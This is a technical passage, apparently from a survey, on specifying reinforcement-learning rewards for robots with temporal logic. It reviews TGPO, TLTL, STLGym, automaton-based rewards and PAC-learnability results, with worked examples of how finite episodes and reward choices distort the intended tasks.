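All three learned policies satisfied their formulas in the runs shown. They also stayed within the motor limits, which an earlier tube controller for the spacecraft exceeded, but the cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 s. Jagabathula and colleagues present the cart's smooth recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down at the boundary. They acknowledge that a brief exit could mean a collision and that their method gives no hard guarantee.

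The reward makes such exits more likely than one might expect from the word "tube". As with the funnel, the width depends only on the time, so in episodes of fixed length it doesn't affect which policy earns the most reward. The agent learns to follow the centre line. Suppose one docking policy is always 0.08 m off the centre, and another follows it perfectly except for ten steps when it is 0.3 m off. Over 101 samples, the first accumulates about 8.1 m of error and the second 3 m. The second policy therefore earns more reward, although only the first is sure to satisfy the formula.

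A tube also commits the agent to one schedule. A robot that waits a second and then repeats the docking run still satisfies the formula, but it is outside the tube for most of the trip and loses reward. The definition of a tube refers only to the formula, so a valid tube may require speeds the robot can't reach.

### Choosing the schedule during training

"Eventually" is hard to reward because it leaves the time open. A schedule that fixes the times, such as "be at A at step 35 and at B at step 120", turns the task into a sequence of ordinary goals. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) build on this in *TGPO* (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization), where the agent trains on many schedules and learns which ones work.

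The method first splits the formula into two kinds of subtask. F[a,b] A becomes "be at A at time t₁", where t₁ can be any moment from a to b. G[a,b] A becomes "be at A throughout [a,b]". An until becomes one of each: reach the second condition at t₁ and keep the first one true up to then. In nested formulas the times add up. The fridge formula

F[0,10] (open ∧ F[0,10] (placed ∧ F[0,5] shut))

has three open times. If they are 8, 7 and 4 s, the door must be open at 8 s, the beer on the shelf at 15 s and the door shut at 19 s. Requirements to reach or stay somewhere become subgoals, in order of their starting times. Requirements to avoid something become constraints that apply alongside them.

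Besides the physical state, the agent observes the time, the number of subgoals completed, whether it has started the current stay, and a flag for each constraint that shows whether it has broken it. It has five sources of reward:

- the margin of the current subgoal at each step, multiplied by 0.5
- 20 for completing a subgoal
- 20 for having completed all of them without breaking a constraint
- a penalty of 1.5 to 3.5, depending on the system, at each step after it breaks a constraint
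- the robustness of the whole formula at the last step

The designer has to tune these weights. An agent that reaches A one step after the scheduled time doesn't complete the subgoal, even if the formula's window is still open. For a stay, the agent gets credit for being in the region at the start and end of the interval, although the formula requires it to stay throughout. Only the margin reward and the final robustness discourage it from leaving in between.

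The policy receives the schedule as an input, so a single network learns to follow many schedules. The critic, a second network that predicts the total future reward from a given state, also receives the schedule, so its predictions can be used to rank schedules before the agent has moved. After training, the program samples schedules, picks the one with the highest predicted reward and runs the policy once with it.

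The basic version, TGPO, trains on random schedules. The enhanced version, TGPO*, also searches for good schedules with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The search starts from a random schedule and repeatedly proposes moving one of its times by one step. It accepts the change if the critic's prediction rises. If the prediction falls by x, it accepts the change with probability e^(−x), so a drop of 1 is accepted 37% of the time. Accepting some drops lets the search leave a good schedule and look for a better one. Each training batch mixes the schedules found by the search with random schedules and with those that have produced the highest robustness so far.

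### How well it works

Meng and colleagues tested five simulated systems: a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a seven-joint robot arm, a quadrotor drone and a four-legged "ant" whose state has 29 numbers. They wrote ten formulas for each system and trained every method with seven random seeds. Episodes had 100 steps, or 200 for the ant. They averaged the success rate over the formulas and 512 starting states.

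TGPO* had the highest overall success rate. It reached 86.46% on the quadrotor and 61.57% on the ant, where most of the other methods stayed below 10%. On the point in a plane, the τ-MDP reached 84.11%, close to TGPO*'s 87.53%. The test gave the other methods an advantage, because they had ten attempts from each starting state and kept the run with the highest robustness, while TGPO* had only one attempt.

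The τ-MDP in this comparison differs from the 2016 original. Tabular Q-learning can't handle continuous states, so Meng and colleagues gave a neural network the entire trajectory as input and used the trajectory's robustness as the reward at the end. A network doesn't need an entry for every history, so the exponential growth disappears, but it still has to find the relevant moments in a long input. For the ant, Meng and colleagues first trained a controller that walks to a given point, so each method only had to choose the points.

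Meng and colleagues label five of the ten formulas for each system "multi-layer" and say they were too complex for the F-MDP. For the point in a plane, two of these five have no nested operators. They fall outside the fragment because they join their operators with "and" without an outer F or G, so the category includes simple formulas as well as deeply nested ones.

A series of tests on the point in a plane shows the effects of memory and reward separately:

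| Observed besides the physical state | Rewards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Final robustness only | 11.73% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, penalty | 46.85% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, penalty, progress | 49.80% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, penalty, distance | 84.59% |
| Time | Robustness, penalty, distance | 47.51% |
| Nothing | Robustness, penalty, distance | 11.43% |
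| Everything | All | 88.99% |

An agent with good memory and a sparse reward did about as badly as one with frequent rewards and no memory. Rewarding the agent for getting closer to its current subgoal made the largest difference. This reward requires a schedule, because without one there is no current subgoal.

An agent rewarded only with final robustness can do much better than 11.73%. The τ-MDP also received no other reward, and it reached 84.11% on the same system, with the whole trajectory as its memory and ten attempts per start. When Meng and colleagues varied the length of the task from 50 to 1,000 steps, the success rates of the τ-MDP, the F-MDP and a network with recurrent memory fell sharply on the longer tasks, while TGPO's stayed high. Two methods that optimise the score of the whole run directly, without assigning credit to single steps, also held up.

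The evidence for the critic-guided search is weaker. Random schedules alone gave a success rate of 80.33%, compared with 88.99% for the full mixture, but the standard deviations over the seven seeds were 8.84 and 9.60 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Using only the schedules that the critic preferred lowered the success rate to 53.79%. Meng and colleagues suspect that an untrained critic narrows the search too early.

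### The time window as room to plan

TGPO treats a time bound as a range and draws a time from it. In one task, the ant must visit two regions, each within 160 steps, while avoiding an obstacle. Meng and colleagues plotted the critic's prediction for every pair of visiting times. It was low when the first visit came within about 40 steps, because the ant can't get there so soon, or when the two visits were too close together. That left two areas of promising schedules, one for each order of visits, and the same policy could carry out both. The critic had learned which visiting times were impossible from experience, without being given equations of motion.

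A tight window would have removed much of this freedom. If both visits had to happen within 40 steps, no good schedule would exist. A wide window allows good schedules but also gives the program more schedules to search. At one step a second, the fridge formula has 11 × 11 × 6 = 726 possible schedules, and at ten steps a second it has about 520,000. But widening the windows hardly increases what the agent has to remember, because it observes the chosen times and its progress, not its past states.

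This advantage depends on the formula having few open times. Meng and colleagues tested formulas with up to five, and they exclude "or" as well as an F inside a G. An "or" would need an extra variable to choose between the options. An F inside a G would need a separate time for every moment the G covers. The alarm rule G[0,60] (alarm → F[0,5] stopped) has both problems, since an implication is a form of "or", and at ten steps a second it would need 601 times. TGPO also doesn't cover the patrol tasks that Aksaray and Venkataraman used, though flags handle them with a few hundred states.

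## Leaving out the bounds when training runs are finite

TGPO uses a formula's time bounds, but Li and colleagues, who made the fridge argument, designed a language without them, called Truncated Linear Temporal Logic (TLTL). Every training episode ends after some number of steps T, so "eventually" can mean "at some step before the episode ends", and "always" can mean "at every step until then".

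They wanted a task language to meet four demands:

- Its basic facts are predicates on the state, such as d ≤ 0.5.
- It gives each run a continuous score, which can serve as a reward.
- It can judge a finite run of any length, including an episode still in progress.
- Its temporal operators can have time bounds but don't need them.

Besides STL, they considered bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL), which needs a time bound on every temporal operator, and LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which needs none. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define LTLf on a sequence of steps that ends. F p is true if p holds at some step up to and including the last. X p ("next") is true if there is a next step and p holds there. This is how Li and colleagues see the four languages:

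| | STL, as defined in 2010 | BLTL | LTLf | TLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates on the state | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Continuous score | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Finite runs of any length | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time bounds | Required | Required | None | None |

TLTL differs only slightly from LTLf and STL. If an engineer replaces each proposition in an LTLf formula with an inequality and applies the usual rules for robustness, the result is TLTL with one operator missing. The 2013 version of STL already allowed unbounded operators and scored them on finite recordings, so it met all four demands. TLTL's grammar has no time bounds, though Li and colleagues say that users can easily add STL's.

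The missing operator is "then", where φ then ψ is true if ψ holds at some step and φ held at an earlier one. Its robustness rule is the same as the rule for until, except that it pairs each candidate step for ψ with the highest earlier margin of φ instead of the lowest. Suppose a robot's margins for being at A are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5 over three steps, and its margins for B are −0.6, −0.1 and 0.4. "A then B" scores 0.2, the smaller of A's highest earlier margin and B's margin at the last step, while "B then A" scores −0.5.

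For predicates, "φ then ψ" is short for F (φ ∧ X F ψ), so the operator shortens formulas but doesn't let them express anything new. The fridge task becomes "open then (placed ∧ shut)", with no time bounds. But a robot that visits B, then A, then B again also satisfies "A then B". To forbid the first visit to B, the designer has to add ¬B U A.

### The arm and the toaster

Li and colleagues first tested TLTL on a simulated three-joint arm that moves in a plane. In the first task, the arm had 200 steps to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the second, it had 500 steps to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles.

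They trained it with relative entropy policy search. In each iteration, the arm makes 20 or 30 runs (the paper gives both numbers), and the algorithm weights each run by e^(R/η), where R is the run's total reward and η is a number it computes. It then moves the policy towards the weighted average. With η = 0.1, a run that scores 0.1 higher counts about 2.7 times as much. The policy has a separate motor command for every time step, plus a fixed correction for the current state, so it can act differently in the same position at step 50 and step 400. This avoids much of the trouble with history dependence, as long as every run follows roughly the same schedule.

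They compared the formula's robustness with two hand-written rewards, using four random seeds for each case. For the first task, the discrete reward gave 5 points for being within 0.2 of the goal and −2 for being inside an obstacle. The distance-based reward subtracted the distance to the goal and added the distances to the obstacles, with weights they chose by grid search. On the first task, the tuned distance-based reward did about as well as the formula. On the second, the formula did much better than either reward, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy.

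The comparison favoured the formula because Li and colleagues measured all the policies by its robustness, which only one group of agents had trained on. They chose this measure because a positive value guarantees that the run satisfies the specification, which is not true of the other rewards.

The other advantage comes from the clause against revisiting a goal, G (p → X G ¬p), where p means "within 0.2 of the goal". If the arm is in the region at one step, it must be outside at the next step and every later step. A visit that lasts two steps therefore violates the formula, even if the arm never comes back. To score ρ, the arm must go from at least ρ inside the edge to at least ρ outside it in a single step, so its score can't exceed half the distance it moves in one step. The hand-written rewards don't require such a quick exit, so agents trained on them may get some of their low scores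 from breaking a rule they never trained on. The clause G ((p ∧ X ¬p) → X G ¬p) would forbid only coming back.

They then taught a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The arm had to reach the slot and never hit the table or the toaster. The gripper had to stay closed until the arm reached the slot, then stay open from the next step on. Training took 80 iterations of 10 runs each, or about 80 minutes of movement. The resulting policy succeeded in all ten trials. A policy trained on a hand-tuned reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper.

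Ten successes put the success rate of the one trained policy, not of the method, above about 74%. The hand-tuned reward had three weights, and Li and colleagues note that an exhaustive search for good ones isn't feasible on a physical robot. The formula also needed some manual work, because they had to rescale the gripper's margins to match the margins for position. To reproduce the reward, it is safer to derive it from the formula than to copy the printed version, which takes the larger of the margins for avoiding the table and avoiding the toaster, while the rules give the smaller. With the larger, the arm could hit either one without a penalty.

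This formula has no written time bounds, but "next" imposes one. The gripper must be closed one step before the arm reaches the slot and open one step after. At 20 commands a second, the gripper has two steps, or 0.1 s, to pass from one threshold to the other.

"Next" also causes trouble at the end of a run. If the arm reaches the slot at the last step, there is no later step at which the gripper has to be open. The printed reward takes a minimum over later steps, and the minimum of an empty set is +∞ by the usual convention, so the run can score as a success with the bread still in the gripper. Under LTLf's definition, any "next" formula is false at the last step, so the same run fails.

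De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, found a similar surprise in DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. Of the 18 standard patterns they checked, all but one keep their meaning on finite sequences of tasks. The exception is meant to stop task b from coming immediately after task a. On a finite sequence, it also forbids a from being the last task, a restriction that none of the published descriptions mention.

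### The episode as a deadline

At the start of an episode with steps 0 to T − 1, F p means the same as F[0,T−1] p, so a short episode can make a task impossible just as a short deadline can. But T is usually a setting in the training program rather than part of the formula, so two engineers can train on the same TLTL formula and still give their robots different tasks by choosing different episode lengths.

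When an unbounded F is nested inside another operator, its window is whatever remains of the episode, so it behaves differently from an F with any fixed bound. In a 60 s episode, for example, G (alarm → F stopped) gives the robot 55 s to stop after an alarm at 5 s, but only 1 s after an alarm at 59 s. If a moving robot needs 3 s to stop and the alarm goes off at a random moment, about 5% of episodes are impossible to pass. With F[0,5], the robot has 5 s to stop after every alarm, provided that the episode runs for at least 5 s after the last alarm that counts.

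Some formulas are impossible to satisfy in a finite episode, however long it is. Suppose a patrol robot has to visit A at least once, go to B after every visit to A, and go to A after every visit to B. It can't be in both places at once. An endless run can meet these requirements, but a finite one can't, because the robot never makes the visit required after its last one. De Giacomo and colleagues use a formula of this form to show how far finite and infinite runs can differ. An agent that trains on it has a satisfaction rate of zero.

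With "always", a short episode makes the task too easy. Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022), in *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, studied a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for 200 steps. Some of the trained policies kept the pole up for 200 steps and dropped it soon afterwards. Training had not penalised a slow drift that ended in a fall at step 220. The full account is in Hamilton's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022).

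### "Eventually always" and the last step

On a finite run, F G p and G F p both mean that p holds at the last step, although they differ on an endless run. A monitor for either formula therefore needs only the latest margin.

If F G p is true on a run whose last step is n, then p holds at every step from some t through n, so it holds at n. Conversely, if p holds at n, then G p is true at n because there are no later steps, so F G p is true. G F p requires that, at every step, p holds then or later. At step n, this means p must hold at n. If it does, the requirement is also met at every earlier step.

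The robustness values collapse in the same way. Let m(t) be the margin of p at step t.

F G p: the maximum over t of the minimum of m from t to n

G F p: the minimum over t of the maximum of m from t to n

In the first line, every minimum covers step n, so none exceeds m(n), and the minimum at t = n equals m(n). In the second line, every maximum covers step n, so none is below m(n), and the maximum at t = n equals m(n). Both scores are therefore m(n). De Giacomo and Vardi state the equivalence for truth values and conclude that no direct nesting of the two operators is meaningful on finite runs. Indirect nesting can be meaningful, as in the alarm formula, where an implication separates G from F.

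Li and colleagues' first task runs straight into this. Its formula is

F G (d_g < 0.2) ∧ G (outside both obstacles)

where d_g is the distance to the goal. They describe the first part as eventually always staying at the goal. Over 200 steps, it requires only that the arm be within 0.2 of the goal at step 199. An arm that swings through the goal at full speed on that step scores as well as one that has rested there since step 60. An arm that rests there from step 60 to step 198 and then slips off fails.

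The reward simplifies to the smaller of two numbers: 0.2 minus the final distance to the goal, and the worst obstacle margin during the run. An engineer could easily have written that by hand, so it is less surprising that a tuned distance-based reward did about as well on this task. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of temporal logic. The second task is a better test because the order of the three goals still matters on a finite run.

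To require the arm to stay at the goal, the designer has to specify for how long. G[150,199] (d_g < 0.2) requires the arm to spend the last 50 of the 200 steps there. F G[0,49] (d_g < 0.2) lets the 50-step stay start at any time, but if the software cuts off windows at the end of the recording, the formula is true whenever the arm is at the goal on the last step. Adding an outer bound, as in F[0,150] G[0,49] (d_g < 0.2), fixes this because every window then fits inside the episode.

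### Planning a few steps ahead

Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, also used a fragment of STL whose temporal operators have no time bounds. Their agent first takes random actions in a simulator and trains a neural network to predict the next state. To act, it tries many sequences of H actions on the network and picks the one whose predicted run has the highest robustness. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the new state.

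| Task | Formula | H | Mean robustness over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | F (x > 0.4) | 50 | 0.047 |
| Move a robot hand to a point | F (within 0.1 on each axis) | 10 | 0.067 |
| Park a car | F (within 0.02 on each axis) | 5 | 0.017 |
| Follow a car that speeds up and brakes erratically | F G (15 < gap < 50) | 2 | 7.68 |

The hidden bound is now H, which moves along with the agent. A robot 100 steps from its goal doesn't fail at step 50, because the planning window keeps moving forward. But the window must be long enough to include an action's benefit. In the standard version of the hill task, the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up, so the car must first roll backwards to gain speed. Rolling backwards looks like a loss over a few steps, and this task had the largest H.

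A moving window could also let an agent put off arriving forever. A plan that arrives at the last planned step can score as well as one that arrives at once, so an agent that replans after every step could keep choosing the later arrival. Kapoor and colleagues' results show no sign of this, and the robot hand reached its target in every run.

The car-following formula also has the form F G. With H = 2, the agent chooses the action that gives the best gap two steps from now, since that is the last step of the prediction. This rule is sensible for this task because an agent that repeatedly keeps the gap right two steps ahead keeps it right all the time. Replanning thus restores much of the meaning that F G loses on a single finite run. But the mean score of 7.68 had a spread of ±5.47, so some runs came much closer to the limits than others.

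None of these tasks involves a sequence. The agent scores only predicted steps, so if the task were "A then B", any plan made after the robot had left A for B would have to include A again. As before, a flag that records the visit to A would fix this.

### Timed and untimed formulas on a pendulum

Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson's tool, STLGym, replaces the reward in an existing training environment with the robustness of a formula, whose operators may or may not have time bounds. In the sparse setting, the agent gets the robustness once, at the end of the episode. In the dense setting, it gets the robustness of the episode so far at every step, which Li and colleagues' third demand makes possible.

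Hamilton tested both settings on a pendulum that the agent must swing up and hold upright. Each episode had 200 steps of 0.05 s, and θ is the angle from upright in radians. The formula was F G (|θ| < 0.5). Ten agents trained on the sparse reward, ten on the dense one and ten on the environment's own reward, which penalises the angle, the speed and the effort at each step. The dense agents learned fastest, even as measured by the environment's own reward. The sparse agents failed to learn a good policy.

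The last-step result explains much of this. At step t, the episode so far ends at t, so the dense reward is 0.5 − |θ| for the current angle, an ordinary reward that depends only on the current state. Adding it up over 200 steps favours an agent that gets upright early and stays there, which is what the designer wanted. The sparse reward is 0.5 − |θ| at the last step alone. For this formula, a positive sparse score shows only that the pendulum was near upright when the episode stopped, although Hamilton recommends the sparse score for checking whether a policy satisfies the specification.

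The same approach helped with the cart and pole. Hamilton retrained the policies on two F G formulas, one to keep the cart within 0.5 units of the centre and the other to keep the pole within 5° of vertical. In the dense setting, these formulas reward the agent at each step for being near the middle. The retrained policies were still stable at step 500 in the runs shown, although their training episodes had only 200 steps.

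Dense rewards work less well when a formula has to balance speed against safety. Take F (d ≤ 0.5) ∧ G (c ≥ 0.3) on the docking run, scored once a second. At each step, the dense reward is the smaller of the best docking margin so far and the worst clearance margin so far. Now compare the shortcut that reaches the dock in 5 s, and suppose it takes the robot within 0.2 m of the obstacle on the way:

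| | Robustness at the end | Sum of the dense rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Docking run | 0.1 | −18.9 |
| Shortcut | −0.1 | −13.5 |

The sparse reward ranks the safe run above the shortcut, and the dense reward reverses that order. Without discounting, adding up the scores brings back the trade-off that the formula was supposed to remove.

In the last experiment, Hamilton gave the inner operator a time bound. The formula F G[0,10] (|θ| < 0.5) requires the pendulum to stay near upright for 10 steps, or half a second, at some point in the episode. Hamilton expected much the same behaviour as with the untimed formula, but the policies varied more. Some held the pendulum up for longer than others, and the pendulum kept swinging away and coming back.

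Hamilton says this happens because the pendulum moves in a circle, which returns it to a starting position after it leaves the top, and because STLGym can't end an episode once the agent has satisfied the formula. A simpler explanation is the reward. With the time bound, F takes the best half-second so far, and that score can't fall later. Once the pendulum has spent half a second close to upright, the agent loses almost nothing by letting it drop. Without the bound, the dense reward follows the current angle, so the agent loses reward whenever the pendulum is away from upright.

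The experiment doesn't show that untimed formulas train better in general, because Hamilton shows sample episodes rather than satisfaction rates for the timed formula, and the two formulas describe different tasks. The timed formula requires half a second near upright at any time in the episode, while the untimed one constrains the pendulum's position at the end. A timed formula for the intended behaviour would be G[100,199] (|θ| < 0.5), which allows 5 s for the swing and then requires the pendulum to stay up for the rest of the episode.

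## Specifying tasks that never end

A patrol robot might have to alternate indefinitely between checking on a baby and returning to its charger. In temporal logic, the charging part is G F charger, which means that at every step, the robot is at the charger or will be later. On a finite run, the formula no longer requires repeated visits, because it is true exactly when the robot is at the charger at the last step. Adding a bound, as in G F[0,600] charger, limits the gap between visits to 600 time units. This makes a missed visit detectable, but someone has to choose the limit.

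An agent can still learn G F charger from finite episodes if it earns reward for progress along the way.

### Turning endless visits into a reward

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts by translating an LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of modes that changes mode according to which predicates hold. For "visit the baby and the charger again and again", three modes are enough: "baby next", "charger next" and "round complete", which leads straight back to "baby next". The agent observes the current mode along with its physical state, so the automaton is another form of state augmentation.

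"Round complete" is an accepting mode. A run satisfies the formula if it visits an accepting mode infinitely often, which is the Büchi condition. A robot fails if it completes a thousand rounds and then stops for good.

For formulas such as F G safe ("eventually stay in the safe area forever"), the agent gets an extra action that commits it to staying in the safe area from then on. It needs this action because arriving there doesn't show that it will stay. If the agent leaves after committing, the automaton enters a mode from which it can never accept. The agent can't withdraw the commitment, but it can commit at a different moment in the next episode.

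The reward is 1 − γ_B at every step in an accepting mode and 0 at every other step. There are also two discount factors, γ_B for accepting steps and γ, which is much closer to 1, for the rest. The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, four patrol robots earn the following returns, counted from their first completed round:

| Robot | Satisfies the formula? | Return |
|---|---|---|
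| Completes a round every 40 steps, forever | Yes | 0.96 |
| Completes a round every 40 steps, stops after 5 rounds | No | 0.05 |
| Completes a round every 40 steps, stops after 100 rounds | No | 0.62 |
| Completes a round every 1,000 steps, forever | Yes | 0.50 |

The last two are in the wrong order. Raising γ_B to 0.999 and γ to 0.9999999 corrects this, giving 0.10 to the robot that stops after 100 rounds and 0.91 to the slow one. But a robot that stops after 10,000 rounds would still score close to 1.

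In 2019 Bozkurt and colleagues proved that a policy's expected return approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as both factors approach 1, with γ approaching it faster. Beyond some threshold, the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves a similar theorem under an additional assumption. Both proofs show only that suitable values exist. Yang, Littman and Carbin point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that the threshold depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) therefore treats such rewards as stand-ins that match the formula only in a limit no program can reach.

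In practice, the stand-in can work well. The 2019 experiments included the baby patrol on a grid of 20 cells, where the robot slips sideways on 20% of its moves. It must avoid a danger zone, and if it wakes the baby, it must notify an adult before it goes back to charging. The automaton for this formula has 47 modes, so the agent has 47 × 20 = 940 combined states. After 100,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, it had learned the whole routine. The task remains endless even though each episode stops by step 1,000, because Q-learning adds the predicted value of the next state to every reward, including the last.

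### What finitely many samples can guarantee

An engineer also wants to know how good a policy is after a limited amount of training. The usual standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). The engineer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

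Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it is true. An STL formula over numbered steps is finitary if every temporal operator has a time bound, since its horizon can serve as H. The formulas F dock, G clear and G F charger are not finitary.

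Two example houses illustrate the idea of the proof. In each, a robot stands in front of two buttons. One opens the way to the dock, and the other opens a chute to the basement, from which the robot can't return. In one house the left button leads to the dock, and in the other the right button does. Each press works with a small probability p and otherwise does nothing.

The task is F dock. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button will reach the dock sooner or later with probability 1. But until a press works, the agent can't tell which house it is in. The chance that N presses all do nothing is (1 − p)^N, and after that the agent can only guess. No policy is good in both houses, because any policy's chances of success in the two houses add up to 1. In at least one house, then, the agent ends up with a bad policy with probability at least (1 − p)^N / 2. Keeping this at or below δ requires

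N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this means:

| Chance p that a press works | Presses needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | About 1.6 million |

Both houses have three states and two actions whatever p is, so the PAC standard doesn't allow the number of samples, N, to grow as p shrinks. But for any N the engineer picks, N samples are too few if p is small enough.

A deadline removes the problem. Suppose the robot has to reach the dock within 100 presses. If p is one in a million, even the correct button succeeds only 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. With ε = 0.1, the choice matters only if p is above about 0.00105. For any such p, 1,528 training presses are enough, so the engineer doesn't need to know p. Longer deadlines require more training. If the robot has 10,000 presses to reach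 the dock, the agent needs about 153,000 training presses.

"Always" has the same difficulty as "eventually". In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) describe an agent that must stay in its initial state forever. One action always keeps it there, and the other lets it slip out with probability p. Repeating the risky action is certain to fail over an endless run, but over 100 steps with p at one in a million, it fails 0.01% of the time. In general, a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small error in a finite-horizon objective, but it can completely change an infinite one.

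To cover every formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues show that each has a run whose verdict could always be reversed later. For G F charger, one example is an endless patrol that keeps returning to the charger, since the robot could still leave it forever after any number of visits. They build a pair of environments that repeat this run in a loop with a rare exit, which reduces the problem to the two-button problem. They also tested several published algorithms on the two-button problem, including the 2019 method, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

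This is the strongest theoretical argument for time bounds, but it concerns the worst case. An engineer who knows that every button works at least once in a hundred presses doesn't face the problem. The theorem is also about environments with finitely many states, while most robots have continuous positions and speeds.

### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

Knowing a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability restores the guarantee for unbounded formulas. If p is at least 0.001, for example, 1,609 presses are enough to solve the two-button problem.

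Perez and colleagues use a measure of time instead. In a finite environment, a run of any policy eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Their ε-recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state of such a set twice. A run of that length therefore probably includes every state it would keep revisiting. Given the recurrence time, their algorithm meets the PAC standard, and the number of samples it needs also grows polynomially with it.

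An engineer who doesn't know the recurrence time can calculate an upper limit from the smallest transition probability, but this limit is often too large to use. For 5 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 3 million steps. For 20 states, the size of the baby patrol's grid, it is about 10²² steps.

If nobody knows any such number, the algorithm can try smaller and smaller guesses. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that trains in stages. In stage k, it assumes that no transition is rarer than 1/2^k and aims for an error and a failure probability of 1/2^k. If the rarest transition has probability 0.001, the assumption is true from stage 10 onwards. The failure probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The permitted error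 also shrinks until only optimal policies meet it. From some stage on, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies, but it can't detect when it has reached that stage, because that depends on the unknown probabilities. The proof covers reaching a goal, and a known translation extends it to all of LTL.

The engineer can also accept a different objective by keeping the discount factors fixed. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the automaton rewards are then PAC-learnable. A fixed discount factor acts as a soft deadline. With γ = 0.99999, 100,000 steps without an accepting visit reduce later rewards to 37% of their undiscounted value. So an engineer who leaves the time bound out of the formula still chooses a time scale when setting γ.

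### Automata with clocks

The automata above record the order of events but not the time between them. Checking a rule such as "whenever the robot leaves the target area, it returns within 1 second" requires a clock, and several deadlines may be running at once.

*On MITL and alternating timed automata over infinite words* (Brihaye, Estiévenart and Geeraerts, 2014) explains a type of automaton that tracks deadlines by making copies of itself. Each event that sets a deadline starts a new copy with its clock at zero, while the original still checks for further events. The automaton accepts a run only if every copy accepts it.

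The reward machines for STL that Bozkurt and colleagues published in 2026 combine these clock automata with the 2019 reward. They accept arbitrarily nested formulas, and intervals can run to infinity. Their worked example is

F G (¬near → F[0,1] near)

where "near" means a position x between 3 and 5. From some moment on, whenever the robot leaves this area, it must be back within 1 time unit. The automaton has five modes: not yet committed, on watch, timer running, back in time, and too late. "On watch" and "back in time" are accepting.

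The agent's memory is a list with one entry for each clock value. Each entry divides a weight among the modes, and the weights across the list add up to 1. When the automaton copies itself, the original and the copy each get half of the weight involved. The reward is r times the total weight in accepting modes, with r = 0.1 here. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting modes and 1 − r² in the others.

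To favour runs with a larger margin, the method treats each reading as if it were noisy. On the edge of the area, the robot counts as half inside and half outside. It counts as fully inside only if it is at least 0.5 from the edge. The table adds up the weights over all entries:

| Position x | Time since last reading | On watch | Timer running | Back in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
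| 1.4 (agent commits) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At position 3.1, the robot is 0.1 inside the area, so it counts as 60% inside and 40% outside. Half of the 0.4 stays on watch, and the other half starts a new timer at zero. At 5.0, on the edge, half of the weight on watch counts as outside, and 0.2 of it starts another timer. The older timer has run for 0.9, which is within the limit, so half of its weight moves to "back in time". At 3.8, the robot is well inside. The newer timer has run for only 0.3, so all its weight counts as back in time. The older one has reached 1.2, so its remaining 0.1 is too late.

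All three readings after the commitment are inside the area, so the robot hasn't broken the rule. It still permanently loses a tenth of the weight because it passed too close to the edge. The paper also tests a version without the simulated noise, which would give the full reward of 0.1 at all four readings.

### What the return proves

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The converse doesn't hold, since a run can satisfy the formula and still lose reward because its margins are small. A return of 1 requires the full reward at every step. If the robot first has to travel to a goal, it spends time in non-accepting modes, so even a perfect policy scores below 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

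A return close to 1 can be misleading, because repeated halving leaves little weight for later deadlines, and almost all the deadlines in a task that never ends are late ones. Suppose the agent uses the version without noise and commits while it is inside the area. It then leaves nine times, for one reading each time. By then, 511/512 of the weight is in "back in time", where it earns reward forever. If the agent leaves again and never comes back, it violates the formula but loses only the last 1/512, or 0.2%, of the reward.

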